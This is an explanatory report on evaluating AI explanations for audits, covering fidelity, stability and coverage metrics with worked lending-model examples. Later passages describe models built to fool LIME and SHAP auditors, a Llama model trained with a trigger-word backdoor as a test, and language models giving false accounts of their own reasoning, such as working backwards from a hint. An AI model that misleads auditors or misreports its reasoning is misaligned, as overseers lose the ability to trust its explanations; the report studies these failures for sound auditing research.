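# Measuring the quality of AI explanations in audits: fidelity, stability, coverage, understanding and trust

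## What an audit asks of an explanation

In an AI audit, someone as objective as possible about the outcome assesses whether an AI system meets stated criteria, such as fairness or safety. A regulator may want to know whether a credit model treats comparable applicants alike. A hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model responds to the tumour or to the hospital's name printed on the scan. Accuracy figures alone can't answer these questions, because the questions are about why a model produces its outputs. Auditors therefore often use explanations, which are accounts people can follow of why a model produced a particular output. If the explanations are untrue or cover too few cases, the audit can reach the wrong verdict even if the rest of it was done carefully.

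Definitions of an audit differ on who may carry it out. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe an audit as systematic, independent and evidence-based. They distinguish internal audits, done by an organisation's own team, from external audits by third parties, and note that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely share the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, requires a third party with deep access to non-public information. The auditor checks whether specific claims are true (verification) and measures what a system or company is like (evaluation). Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, require only that auditors be as objective as possible about the capability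 they are checking, so a watchdog, a regulator, a private individual or even the system's own developer can qualify. This broader definition is more convenient for judging explanations, because an untrue explanation misleads developers as well as regulators.

An audit does not have to use explanations. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, because an outsider with good documentation, data records and logs can assess a system that nobody can explain. Explanations are one kind of evidence among several, and the kind of explanation an auditor needs depends on the question. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* with a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court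 wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues say auditors and regulators need explanations that support comparison and a review of aggregate performance, along with a trail of the human and algorithmic decisions behind that performance.

That need bears on the choice between local and global explanations, the most basic division among them. In a March 2025 draft of a technical specification, the standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) call an explanation local if it describes how a model arrived at a single prediction, and global if it describes how the model arrives at its predictions in general. They published the final version that September. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, assign global explanations mainly to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers who want to know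 about their own case. Stumpf and colleagues also think global explanations help auditors most, because most audit criteria concern the whole system. They consider local explanations useful as warning signs, because one case in which a protected attribute drove the decision is reason enough to look further.

### A lending model with four factors

A model small enough to check by hand makes the different forms of explanation easier to compare. Suppose a lender looks at four yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a short credit history, high utilisation (the applicant already uses much of the credit available), a delinquency (a seriously late payment) and many inquiries (recent checks by other lenders). Each condition counts as 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

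score = −5 + 4 × (short history AND high utilisation) + 3 × (delinquency) + 2.5 × (many inquiries)

A higher score is worse for the applicant, and the lender denies the loan when the score is above 0. The effect sizes of 4, 3 and 2.5 come from an example in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). This report adds the constant of −5 and the threshold of 0 to turn the example into a model with decisions to explain.

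Four yes-or-no facts make sixteen possible profiles. The table gives their scores, with denials in bold.

| | Neither delinquency nor many inquiries | Many inquiries only | Delinquency only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilisation (1 profile per cell) | −1 | **1.5** | **2** | **4.5** |
| Only one of these, or neither (3 profiles per cell) | −5 | −2.5 | −2 | **0.5** |

The lender denies six profiles, three in the top row and the three that share the bottom-right cell. The model has three penalties, and the lender denies anyone who incurs at least two. That sentence is a complete global explanation. Credit models in actual use can seldom be explained completely in one sentence, which is one reason so much explanation in practice is local.

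### Four forms of local explanation

*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey of British financial firms in which the most widely used techniques were feature importance and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a credit score, the calculation starts from a reference profile, switches its features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the score changes with each switch. The change can depend on which features have already been switched, so the calculation averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

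An applicant with all four adverse factors scores 4.5 and a reference profile with none scores −5, so there are 9.5 points to divide. The four features can be switched in 24 different orders. A delinquency always adds 3 and many inquiries always add 2.5, so those are their values. A short history adds 4 if high utilisation is already in place and nothing if it is not. Utilisation comes before history in half of the orders, so history's average is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0) / 24 = 2. By the same arithmetic, utilisation also gets 2. The four values add up to 9.5, as they should.

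These numbers measure the gap between the applicant and one particular reference profile. If the reference applicant instead had high utilisation and no other adverse factor, that person would also score −5 and get the loan, but utilisation would not differ between the two profiles. History would then get the full 4 and utilisation would get 0. The attribution changes even though the model and the applicant do not, so an auditor needs the reference profile to interpret it.

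A *rule* states conditions under which the decision stays the same. Anchors, the best-known method for finding rules, returns a range of feature values within which at least a chosen share of cases get the same decision as the applicant. For the applicant with all four factors, one such rule is that anyone with a delinquency and many inquiries is denied. This rule holds for every applicant, whatever their history and utilisation.

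A *counterfactual* gives the smallest change that would have altered the outcome, as in "you would have been approved if you had had no delinquency and few inquiries". For the same applicant, no single change is enough. Removing either the short history or the high utilisation lowers the score to 0.5, removing the delinquency lowers it to 1.5, and removing the inquiries lowers it to 2. Of the six ways to change two factors, five lead to approval. The exception is changing history and utilisation together, because changing either one removes the whole 4 points and changing the other has no further effect. The lender can therefore choose among five true counterfactuals that are equally short.

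*Written reasons* put the explanation in sentences. American law already requires them in lending. According to Shanklin and colleagues, a creditor that turns down an application must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. One procedure, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, fills in the notice with the factors that have the largest Shapley values. If the notice had room for two reasons, it would list the delinquency and the inquiries for the applicant above.

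An explanation written in sentences can be either a rationale or a justification, an ambiguity that is mostly absent from numerical explanations. ISO/IEC's draft defines a rationale as the information on which the system based its decision, and a justification as information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Both count as explanations under the draft. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defended the second kind, describing an explanation as a well-founded argument that the conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Such an argument can help someone decide whether to accept an answer. But an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model relies on, say, an applicant's postcode cannot use it as evidence, because a sound case for denial can be made for many applicants whom the model rejected on other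 grounds.

### Auditing with explanations and auditing explanations

"Explanation auditing" can mean either using explanations to learn about a system or checking whether the explanations themselves are any good.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how explanations help an auditor learn about a system. In its set-up, a company holds a confidential model. The auditor submits cases, receives a decision and an explanation for each, and must then decide whether the model is sensitive to a given feature, meaning that changing this feature alone can change a decision. One example is a home postcode that stands in for race. With decisions alone, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in the postcode until a pair gets different decisions. If 1% of pairs do, it takes about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one.

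Counterfactuals can cut this to a single query if the model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold. The boundary between approval and denial is then flat, and the shortest path crosses it at a right angle, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If the postcode is the same in the case and its counterfactual, its weight is zero and the model ignores it in every case.

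The linear shortcut fails for the four-factor lending model, which is not linear because history and utilisation count only in combination. Suppose an applicant has a delinquency and many inquiries but a long history and low utilisation. The lender denies the loan at 0.5, and the counterfactual is to remove either the delinquency or the inquiries, with no change to utilisation. An auditor who applied the shortcut would wrongly conclude that the model ignores utilisation, which is one of the two factors in the model's largest penalty.

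Audits of language models follow the same pattern with different tools. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives an example that treats the audit as a decision problem. A bias in the training data has made a model sycophantic, and a researcher who inspects the model with sparse autoencoders (tools that break a network's internal activity into more readable parts) must decide which bias to name as the cause. The explanation is valuable to the extent that it improves that decision.

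Yadav and colleagues assume for their main results that the company answers truthfully. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) drops that assumption and audits the explanations themselves. A company that wants to look fair controls both the model and the software that explains it, and earlier research has shown that it can make such software produce whatever explanation it prefers. The paper defines a local explanation as a pair consisting of a region around the case and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model inside that region. The auditor then estimates how often the classifier and the model disagree there. Rules fit this definition directly and several attribution methods fit it implicitly, but Shapley values do not, because they come with neither a region nor a classifier. Passing the check is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation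 whose classifier closely matches the model can still mislead in some other way.

An auditor who relies on explanations needs to check them before using them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) sets out a sequence for doing this with models that look for defects in manufactured goods, using heatmaps over the image as explanations. The inspector first decides what the explanation is for and confirms that the model predicts well. The inspector then generates heatmaps with a method that suits the model's architecture and tests them against controls that include random heatmaps. If the heatmaps do no better than the controls, the inspector looks for the cause before anyone uses them.

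### The Dagstuhl list

In a review of 160 publications, Timo Speith counted nearly 250 qualities that researchers have said an explanation should have. He presented the count at Dagstuhl seminar 25142, where 20 researchers in AI and human-computer interaction met from 30 March to 2 April 2025, partly to decide which qualities matter for which use. For audits, Stumpf and colleagues name a handful as most important and set two aside.

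| Criterion | Meaning | Typical evidence | In an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual understanding | How accurate the auditor's grasp of the system is | Questions with right answers | Most important |
| Fidelity | Whether the explanation is true of the model | Change what the explanation names and watch the output | Most important |
| Stability | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | Compare explanations across similar cases | Most important |
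| Coverage | How many of the relevant cases the explanations account for | Count cases | Most important |
| Self-reported trust | How far the auditor professes to trust the system | Questionnaire | Most important |
| Human-AI performance | How well person and system do the task together | Task results | Not relevant |
| Reliance | Whether people follow the system's advice or hand tasks to it | Observed behaviour | Not relevant |

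This is a working group's judgement, stated in a few lines. Stumpf and colleagues cite no experiment for it, and they do not follow it exactly in their own worked example, a fairness check on software that screens job applicants. There they add two measures that are not on the list: whether people find the explanations satisfying, and whether they perceive the system as fair.

Part of the Dagstuhl list has support from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues. Writing for bank supervisors, they warn of explanations that do not represent the model's actual decision, that change drastically after small changes to the data, and that fail to hold for a wider population. These are failures of fidelity, stability and coverage. None of the limitations they describe corresponds to self-reported trust, which is the odd entry on the Dagstuhl list. The requirement that the auditor "should believe that they trust the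 system" sounds more like a hoped-for result of an audit than a measure of the evidence.

Stumpf and colleagues also concede that good explanations will not be enough to complete every audit. A security check may depend on where the training data came from. In lending, nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so part of the record needed to judge the model's fairness does not exist. Explaining the model also cannot show whether the lender told applicants enough about the process, because that concerns the lender's conduct.

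The report excludes performance and reliance from audits in one sentence, without giving a reason. The reason is probably that an auditor judges a system without using it to do its job. The exclusion doesn't extend to other settings. For software that helps a nurse decide which patient gets the last intensive-care bed, the report makes both performance (whether the nurse picks the right patient) and reliance (whether she follows the software's advice when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong) central to the evaluation.

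## Fidelity: whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation's fidelity is the degree to which it is true of the model it explains. Many papers call this faithfulness, but Stumpf and colleagues think that word can mislead because it suggests belief or trust. They advise researchers to check fidelity before running any study with people, because an explanation has to be technically sound before its other qualities matter.

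Fidelity is different from plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to a person. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds and measured how much of each explanation fell on the shape. For one type of network, three attribution methods put about 95% of the attribution on the shape when every shape appeared equally often on every background. The figure dropped to about 50% when some shapes mostly appeared on particular backgrounds, because the network had learned to use the background. Those explanations look wrong to anyone who expects a shape classifier to use shapes, but an auditor would want to see them because they reveal that the network relies on a shortcut.

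Researchers often grade heatmaps by comparing them with the region a person marked as relevant, which rewards plausibility. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this grade doesn't depend on which model made the prediction. A heatmap that covered the tumour would get a perfect score even if the model had based its prediction on the hospital's name on the scan.

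Fidelity is also separate from the model's accuracy, because an explanation can correctly describe how the model reached a wrong prediction. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) scored three attribution methods on 32 datasets and three kinds of model, and found only a weak relation between these scores and how well the models predicted. Fidelity tended to be lower on cases that all three models got wrong, but not always. In the group of most accurate models, one method's fidelity averaged 0.99 (out of 1) on the cases every model got wrong and 0.91 on the cases every model got right.

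### The formulas

Nobody can read fidelity off a complex model directly, so researchers change the input and watch the output. Let s(x) be the model's score for case x, arranged so that a higher score gives more support to the output under explanation. The lending model's score already works this way for a denial. Two of the best-known measures apply to a set of named features:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the named features)

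sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named features)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the features it names should lower the model's score. Its sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should be enough to maintain the score. A large sufficiency value therefore means that the named features were insufficient, so "sufficiency loss" is a clearer name. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures in 2020 for text, where removal means deleting words. In tabular data, removal usually means replacing a feature's value with one from a reference profile.

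Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, applies to attributions:

infidelity = average over changes I of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

φ is the list of attributions, and I is the list of changes to the features. Multiplying each attribution by its feature's change and adding up the results gives φ · I, the fall in score that the attributions predict. The square brackets contain the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls, so zero is a perfect score.

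There are many more measures. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight of them in a common form and sort them into three families.

| Family | An explanation scores well if | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features moves the score | Comprehensiveness; AOPC; PGI |
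| Retained support and invariance | The named features alone keep the score high, or disturbing the rest leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency; insertion AUC; PGU |

Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and measures how well the drops in the model's score correlate with the sums of the removed features' attributions. AOPC averages the drops in score as features are removed from the highest-ranked down, while insertion AUC measures how the score recovers as features are put back in the same order. PGI measures how much the output changes when random noise is added to the top-ranked features, and PGU does the same for the other features. A high PGI and a low PGU are good.

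### One applicant, opposite verdicts

In the lending model, these measures can conflict even though the model is fully known. The applicant with all four adverse factors scores 4.5. Here, removing a factor means setting it to 0.

Suppose the explanation names the delinquency and the inquiries. Removing them lowers the score to −1, so comprehensiveness is 5.5. Keeping only them gives a score of 0.5, so the sufficiency loss is 4. Suppose instead that the explanation names utilisation and the delinquency. Removing both eliminates the 4-point penalty and the 3 points for the delinquency, so comprehensiveness is 7. Keeping only those two gives a score of −2, a sufficiency loss of 6.5, because high utilisation adds nothing without a short history.

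| Named pair | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation and delinquency | **7** | 6.5 |
| Utilisation and inquiries | 6.5 | 7 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | **4** |
| History and utilisation | 4 | 5.5 |

(History can stand in for utilisation in the top two rows without changing the numbers.)

The pair of utilisation and delinquency scores higher on comprehensiveness, but the pair of delinquency and inquiries scores higher on sufficiency. The measures disagree because of the joint penalty. Removing either of the penalty's two features takes away all 4 points, so comprehensiveness credits all 4 to any pair that contains at least one of those features. Sufficiency credits them only to the pair that contains both.

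Keeping only the named features is the same as removing all the others, so the sufficiency loss of any pair in the table equals the comprehensiveness of the pair left out. Naming the delinquency and the inquiries gives a comprehensiveness of 5.5, but the omitted pair, history and utilisation, still has a comprehensiveness of 4. A high comprehensiveness score therefore can't rule out an unnamed feature that also drives the decision. An auditor who suspects that a list of reasons omits something has to test the model by changing the features the explanation leaves out.

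The results change again if the auditor looks at decisions instead of scores. The explanation that cites delinquency and inquiries passes both tests, because the lender denies the loan when only those two factors are present and approves it when they are removed. The explanation that cites utilisation and delinquency passes only the removal test, because the lender approves an applicant with just those two factors.

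Attributions incur the same penalty. The applicant's Shapley values (2 each for history and utilisation, 3 for the delinquency, 2.5 for the inquiries) predict that correcting utilisation alone would lower the score by 2, but it actually lowers it by 4. If the infidelity formula averages the squared errors over the four single corrections, the Shapley values score (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2. A rival attribution that gives history and utilisation 4 each and keeps the other two values unchanged scores 0, the best possible result.

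But the rival attribution double-counts when history and utilisation change together. It predicts a fall of 8, whereas the Shapley values correctly predict 4. Averaged over all fifteen ways of removing one or more factors, infidelity is about 2.1 for the Shapley values and 4.3 for the rival, so the Shapley values do better. Averaged over pairs only, it is about 2.7 for both. The same formula therefore gives three different results for the same two attributions, depending on which changes the auditor tries.

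Shanklin and colleagues prove the general point with another small model with four yes-or-no features. The model gives their example case a score of 20, and removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions. To measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they count each attribution's two highest-ranked features as the ones named.

| Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
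|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution scores best on one measure, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The attribution in the bottom row names the two features that matter least on their own, but removing both eliminates 19 of the 20 points. A developer could therefore get a good fidelity score for any of these explanations by choosing the measure that favors it.

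### What the explanation is supposed to mean

Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement between metrics comes from what each is defined to capture, rather than how well it captures it. They don't think most of it comes from researchers meaning different things by faithfulness, because all eight metrics share a standard: they score an explanation by how the model responds to altered inputs. Nor do they think most of it comes from the metrics being imperfect measures of one agreed quantity, because the rewritten versions reproduce the original rankings exactly.

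Their own diagnosis is that an explanation does not fix its own claim. A list such as "delinquency and many inquiries" could mean that the denial depended on those facts, or that those facts were enough for a denial. Attribution numbers could be a forecast of how the score would change, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few features. Comprehensiveness is the right test on one reading and the wrong test on another. If that is correct, waiting for researchers to discover the one true fidelity metric is a mistake, and an auditor has to make and defend three choices:

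- the comparisons: which altered cases to try, and what to put in place of a removed feature
- the assessment: what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- the aggregation: how to combine the results, for instance as an average or a correlation

The argument is persuasive for these eight measures, but they share a standard partly because of how Shanklin and colleagues chose them. The selection leaves out tests that change the model itself, such as retraining it without the features an explanation ranks highest. Shanklin and colleagues also say some choices, including what to substitute for a removed feature, may count as measurement error in one setting and as a difference in meaning in another.

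Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that an American lender sends to a refused applicant. Their firmest conclusion concerns the reference profile, against which the applicant is compared. The Wells Fargo procedure uses a very favourable profile in its illustration, at the 75th percentile on each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue instead for an approved applicant close to the approval threshold. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the loan rather than approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who was only just approved. One of the example methods in the official guidance makes much the same comparison. The notice is also meant to help people see where they fell short of qualifying, and a comparison with an ideal borrower would make that less clear.

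In the lending model, the approved profile nearest the threshold scores −1 and has only a short history and high utilisation against it. Compared with this profile, there are 5.5 points to explain, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. The history and utilisation contribute nothing because both applicants share them. But an applicant with a short history and a delinquency, who scores −2, also gets the loan. Compared with that applicant, the reasons are utilisation (4 points) and the inquiries (2.5 points). A reference near the threshold is better than an ideal borrower, but an auditor still has to say which applicant near the threshold they chose and why.

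How to attribute the joint penalty remains unsettled. Splitting it evenly, as Shapley values do, avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but it also keeps history and utilisation off the two-reason notice. If the utilisation entry was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than fixing either of the listed factors. The framework from Shanklin and colleagues identifies this choice but leaves it to the auditor. They don't conclude that lenders should rank reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone. Some penalties apply when either of two factors is present, so correcting only one changes nothing and neither would appear on the notice.

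### The case that the measures are unreliable

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, conclude that current fidelity metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They tested the metrics on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Anyone can follow the path a case takes through the tree, so the true explanation is known, and a sound metric should give it a perfect score.

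One tree was trained on images of simple shapes against a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Each set had 52,000 images, including 2,000 for testing.

| Measure | Perfect score | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
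| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

None of the four gave the perfect score, and three got much worse on textured images. On black backgrounds, infidelity for single images ranged from 0 to 481.

These results are weaker evidence against the measures than they appear, for the reason that Shanklin and colleagues give. The path through the tree shows which pixels the tree used but not how important each one was, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues took importance numbers from impurity, a statistic that the training algorithm uses to choose the tree's questions. Infidelity and the two faithfulness measures test how well importance numbers predict how far the output would move if a pixel changed, and impurity isn't a prediction of that. There is also no reason to expect a 1 from region perturbation. It reports an average fall in the output, so even a flawless explanation gets a low number if the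 output can't fall far.

The drop in faithfulness correlation between the two sets of images, from 0.79 to 0.30, is harder to explain away, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built the explanations in the same way both times. They attribute the drop to the altered images. Blacking out part of a picture with a black background leaves it much like the others, but a black patch on a texture is unlike anything in the training data. The two trees also differed, so the altered images may not explain the whole drop, but choosing a different meaning of fidelity wouldn't fix the problem.

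Other checks on the metrics don't need a true explanation. In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychology, where researchers need to check whether two questionnaires measure the same trait. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they found that popular metrics correlated only weakly with one another, and that the method ranked highest on one metric often ranked last on another. Some metrics also depended heavily on settings their inventors had not documented. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, add that people can exploit such settings, for example by adjusting them until a preferred method scores best.

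Pereira and colleagues give a recent example of the disagreement. Their three attribution methods scored very differently on the faithfulness estimate, which changes features one at a time and correlates the changes in output with the attributions. Feature ablation, which replaces each feature with its average and records the change in output, had group averages between 0.79 and 0.99. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had averages between 0.21 and 0.57. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the model's outputs on artificial variants of the case, had averages between −0.10 and 0.50. When they scored the same explanations by selectivity, which removes features in order of importance, the three methods' averages were never more than about 0.04 apart.

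Feature ablation's near-perfect scores are suspicious because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, the method and the metric change the input in almost the same way. Rawal and colleagues argue that when a metric is based on how well attributions predict the model's outputs on a set of artificial cases, attributions fitted to those same outputs will get the best possible score by construction. LIME scores best when the metric uses squared errors and one kind of random noise, and SHAP scores best with a different set of artificial cases. The scores then mostly reflect how closely each explainer resembles the metric.

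Similar fidelity scores can also mislead, because the explanations behind them may differ. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) compared methods that rank the columns of a relational database by their importance to a model. In one comparison, two methods produced noticeably different rankings (their similarity was 0.68) but got almost the same fidelity scores. An auditor who wanted to know which columns the model used could not have used the scores to choose between the two methods.

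*Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the usual advice, which is to use several different metrics and report where they disagree. This is better than reporting only the most flattering one. But if Shanklin and colleagues are right, an auditor can learn little from the scores until someone decides which metric fits the question.

### Inputs that could never occur

The black patches illustrate a problem with nearly every measure so far. Removing features from a case produces an input that may be unlike any the model will ever receive in use, and the model's output on that input may be poor evidence of how it handles real cases.

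The problem is easy to see in network security because traffic records obey strict rules. The largest packet in a connection can't be smaller than the average packet, and some fields must be zero unless the connection uses a particular protocol. An explanation method that replaces the value of one field and leaves the rest alone can easily create a record that no network could produce. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) compares standard attribution methods with versions that respect such rules, on four datasets and three kinds of classifier.

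For LIME, the rule-abiding version samples realistic values and repairs any record that breaks a rule. Its fidelity score had the opposite sign from the standard version's in 5 of 12 comparisons. In the neural networks the ranking of methods changed as well:

| Method | Standard version | Rule-respecting version |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
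| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

(Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both explain a neural network by comparing the case with a reference input.) The low score doesn't establish that realistic inputs made LIME worse. El-Mahmoud and colleagues scored every version by replacing top-ranked features with their averages, and an average can break the rules too. The problem may therefore be the explanation or the metric, and we can't tell which from the score.

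They also prove a result that applies well beyond network traffic. Suppose two models give the same output on every input that could really occur. If an explanation method and its fidelity metric use only those inputs, both models get the same explanation and the same score. If the metric also uses inputs that could not occur, the two models can get different scores. That is a serious defect for an auditor, who cares what a model does to real applicants.

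Rawal and colleagues therefore propose testing explanations only on real data. Their method, AXE, works like this for each case:

1. Take the few features that the explanation ranks highest, say the top three.
2. Ignore all other features and find the real cases in the dataset that are most similar on those few.
3. Look up what the model predicted for these neighbours, and use their predictions to guess its prediction for the case in question.
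4. Count the explanation as successful if the guess is right.

The final score is the share of successes across the dataset. The reasoning is that important features should separate the cases the model treats differently, so someone who knows only those features should be able to predict its output. AXE never runs the model on invented cases.

To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used models from a known attack. On real data, each model bases its predictions only on a protected feature, such as sex in a credit model or race in a criminal justice model. But the model is built to behave differently on the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP creates, so that these methods report a harmless "foil" feature as the most important one. Because the feature each model really uses is known, a good metric should give a higher score to an explanation that names the protected feature than to one that names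 a foil. They made ten such comparisons across three datasets.

AXE got all ten right, scoring the true explanations at least 0.955 and the foils at most 0.765. PGI got three of the ten wrong, and PGU got seven wrong. The result fits the theoretical argument that a model built to fool LIME and SHAP also tends to fool metrics that probe it in a similar way.

AXE also has a weakness that matters a great deal for audits of discrimination. It rewards explanations for naming features that predict the model's output, even if the model doesn't use those features. If a lender's model used race, and postcode was closely correlated with race, an explanation that named only postcode would score nearly as well as the true one. Changing the postcode while keeping race the same would expose the error, but might create an unrealistic applicant. An auditor therefore has to choose between testing the model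 on cases that don't occur and being unable to separate features that always occur together.

It can also be coarse. If all sixteen profiles in the lending model are equally common, the lender refuses everyone who shares a delinquency and many inquiries with the applicant, and three quarters of those who share any other pair of factors. The guess is correct if most neighbours were refused, so with a large enough sample all six pairs pass, including those that comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank in opposite orders.

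### Scrambled models and models with known reasoning

An older test, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), is much easier to pass. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones and produced the heatmaps again. This erases everything the network learned, so a heatmap that describes what it learned should change. Some popular methods produced much the same heatmap before and after, which meant they were mostly tracing the edges in the image.

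Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on the model in some way, and the explanation could still be false. Deciding whether an explanation passes also takes some judgement. Seth and Sankarapu cite later studies in which the result changed with the order of scrambling and with how the heatmaps were compared.

A stronger check uses a model whose reasoning is known because someone built it in. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a research agenda for studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes two ways to make such a model. Researchers can compile a simple program into a network's weights, so that the network carries out exactly that program, or they can train an ordinary network under constraints that force it to compute its answer in a prescribed way.

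Lee and colleagues built small networks that each isolate one kind of reasoning. In one network, a feature cancels another, and in a second, the weight of a numeric feature depends on a categorical one. They compared attributions from seven method variants with the values that the design implied. On a plain weighted sum, nearly every method matched those values to within 0.005, but differences appeared when features interacted.

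Their network for a logical AND is the closest to the lending model's joint penalty. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT made no error on it, and LIME's error was about 0.06. Of the two methods that estimate Shapley values, one that samples orderings of the features had an error of 0.010, while Kernel SHAP had an error of 0.355. Both estimate the same quantity, so the gap most likely comes from poor estimation, the thermometer problem that Shanklin and colleagues set aside for the metrics. An auditor who receives "Shapley values" should ask how the company computed them.

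The benchmark also revealed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library, that no user could have noticed from an explanation of a real credit model. Lee and colleagues built a network in which some inputs had no effect on the predicted class. DeepLIFT should give those inputs a score of zero, but Captum's version had an average error of 62.9. The library was applying a normalisation step in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero once they corrected this.

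Even when a model's reasoning is known, we still have to decide what an attribution means. The lending model is completely known, yet the measures applied to it still conflict. Lee and colleagues also had to make this decision, and they derived their correct values by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and seeing what changed. They concede that results on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones. They ran the same tests on trained networks, where errors were usually larger, but a trained network may not have learned quite the intended reasoning, in which case the "correct" values are slightly wrong.

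Their test on a language model shows this difficulty. They trained a small version of Llama, Meta's open model, to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt, so the right explanation of that response is the trigger word. In the version that reacted most reliably, deleting one piece of text at a time gave the trigger word a perfect score of 1.00. Shapley sampling scored 0.67, LIME 0.37, Kernel SHAP 0.14 and integrated gradients 0.04. In a version that reacted less reliably, no method scored above 0.08. The methods may have failed there, or the model may have been responding to other words as well.

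## Fidelity of the reasons that language models write

A language model can write a reason in plain English for any decision it makes, but that reason is just another output of the model under audit. It is much easier to read than a list of attributions and much harder to test. An attribution assigns a number to one input, so an auditor can change that input and compare the result with the number. A written reason has no such number and may not correspond to any single input.

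A sensible reason for a decision may have played no part in it. Suppose a lender's scoring formula counts high utilisation only when the applicant's credit history is short. An applicant with a long history, high utilisation, a delinquency and many inquiries scores 0.5, so the lender denies the loan. A letter giving high utilisation as the reason would match the credit file and seem reasonable to most loan officers, but anyone with the formula could check that utilisation added nothing to the score. If a language model had made the decision, the letter could look the same, and there would be no formula to check it against.

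Many researchers rely on the reasoning that language models write, despite doubts about its fidelity. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on models that reason in writing. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

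### Before the answer and after it

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each piece of text the model generates can depend on everything before it, so the reasoning can influence the answer. An explanation requested after the answer can't have influenced it. It can only be a report of how the model reached the answer, and that report may be wrong.

Barez and colleagues describe how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method gives the right sum, but the model's description left out the lookup.

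Writing the reasoning before the answer doesn't guarantee that it matches how the model reached the answer either. In another case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the internal trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked an intermediate value that would give 4.

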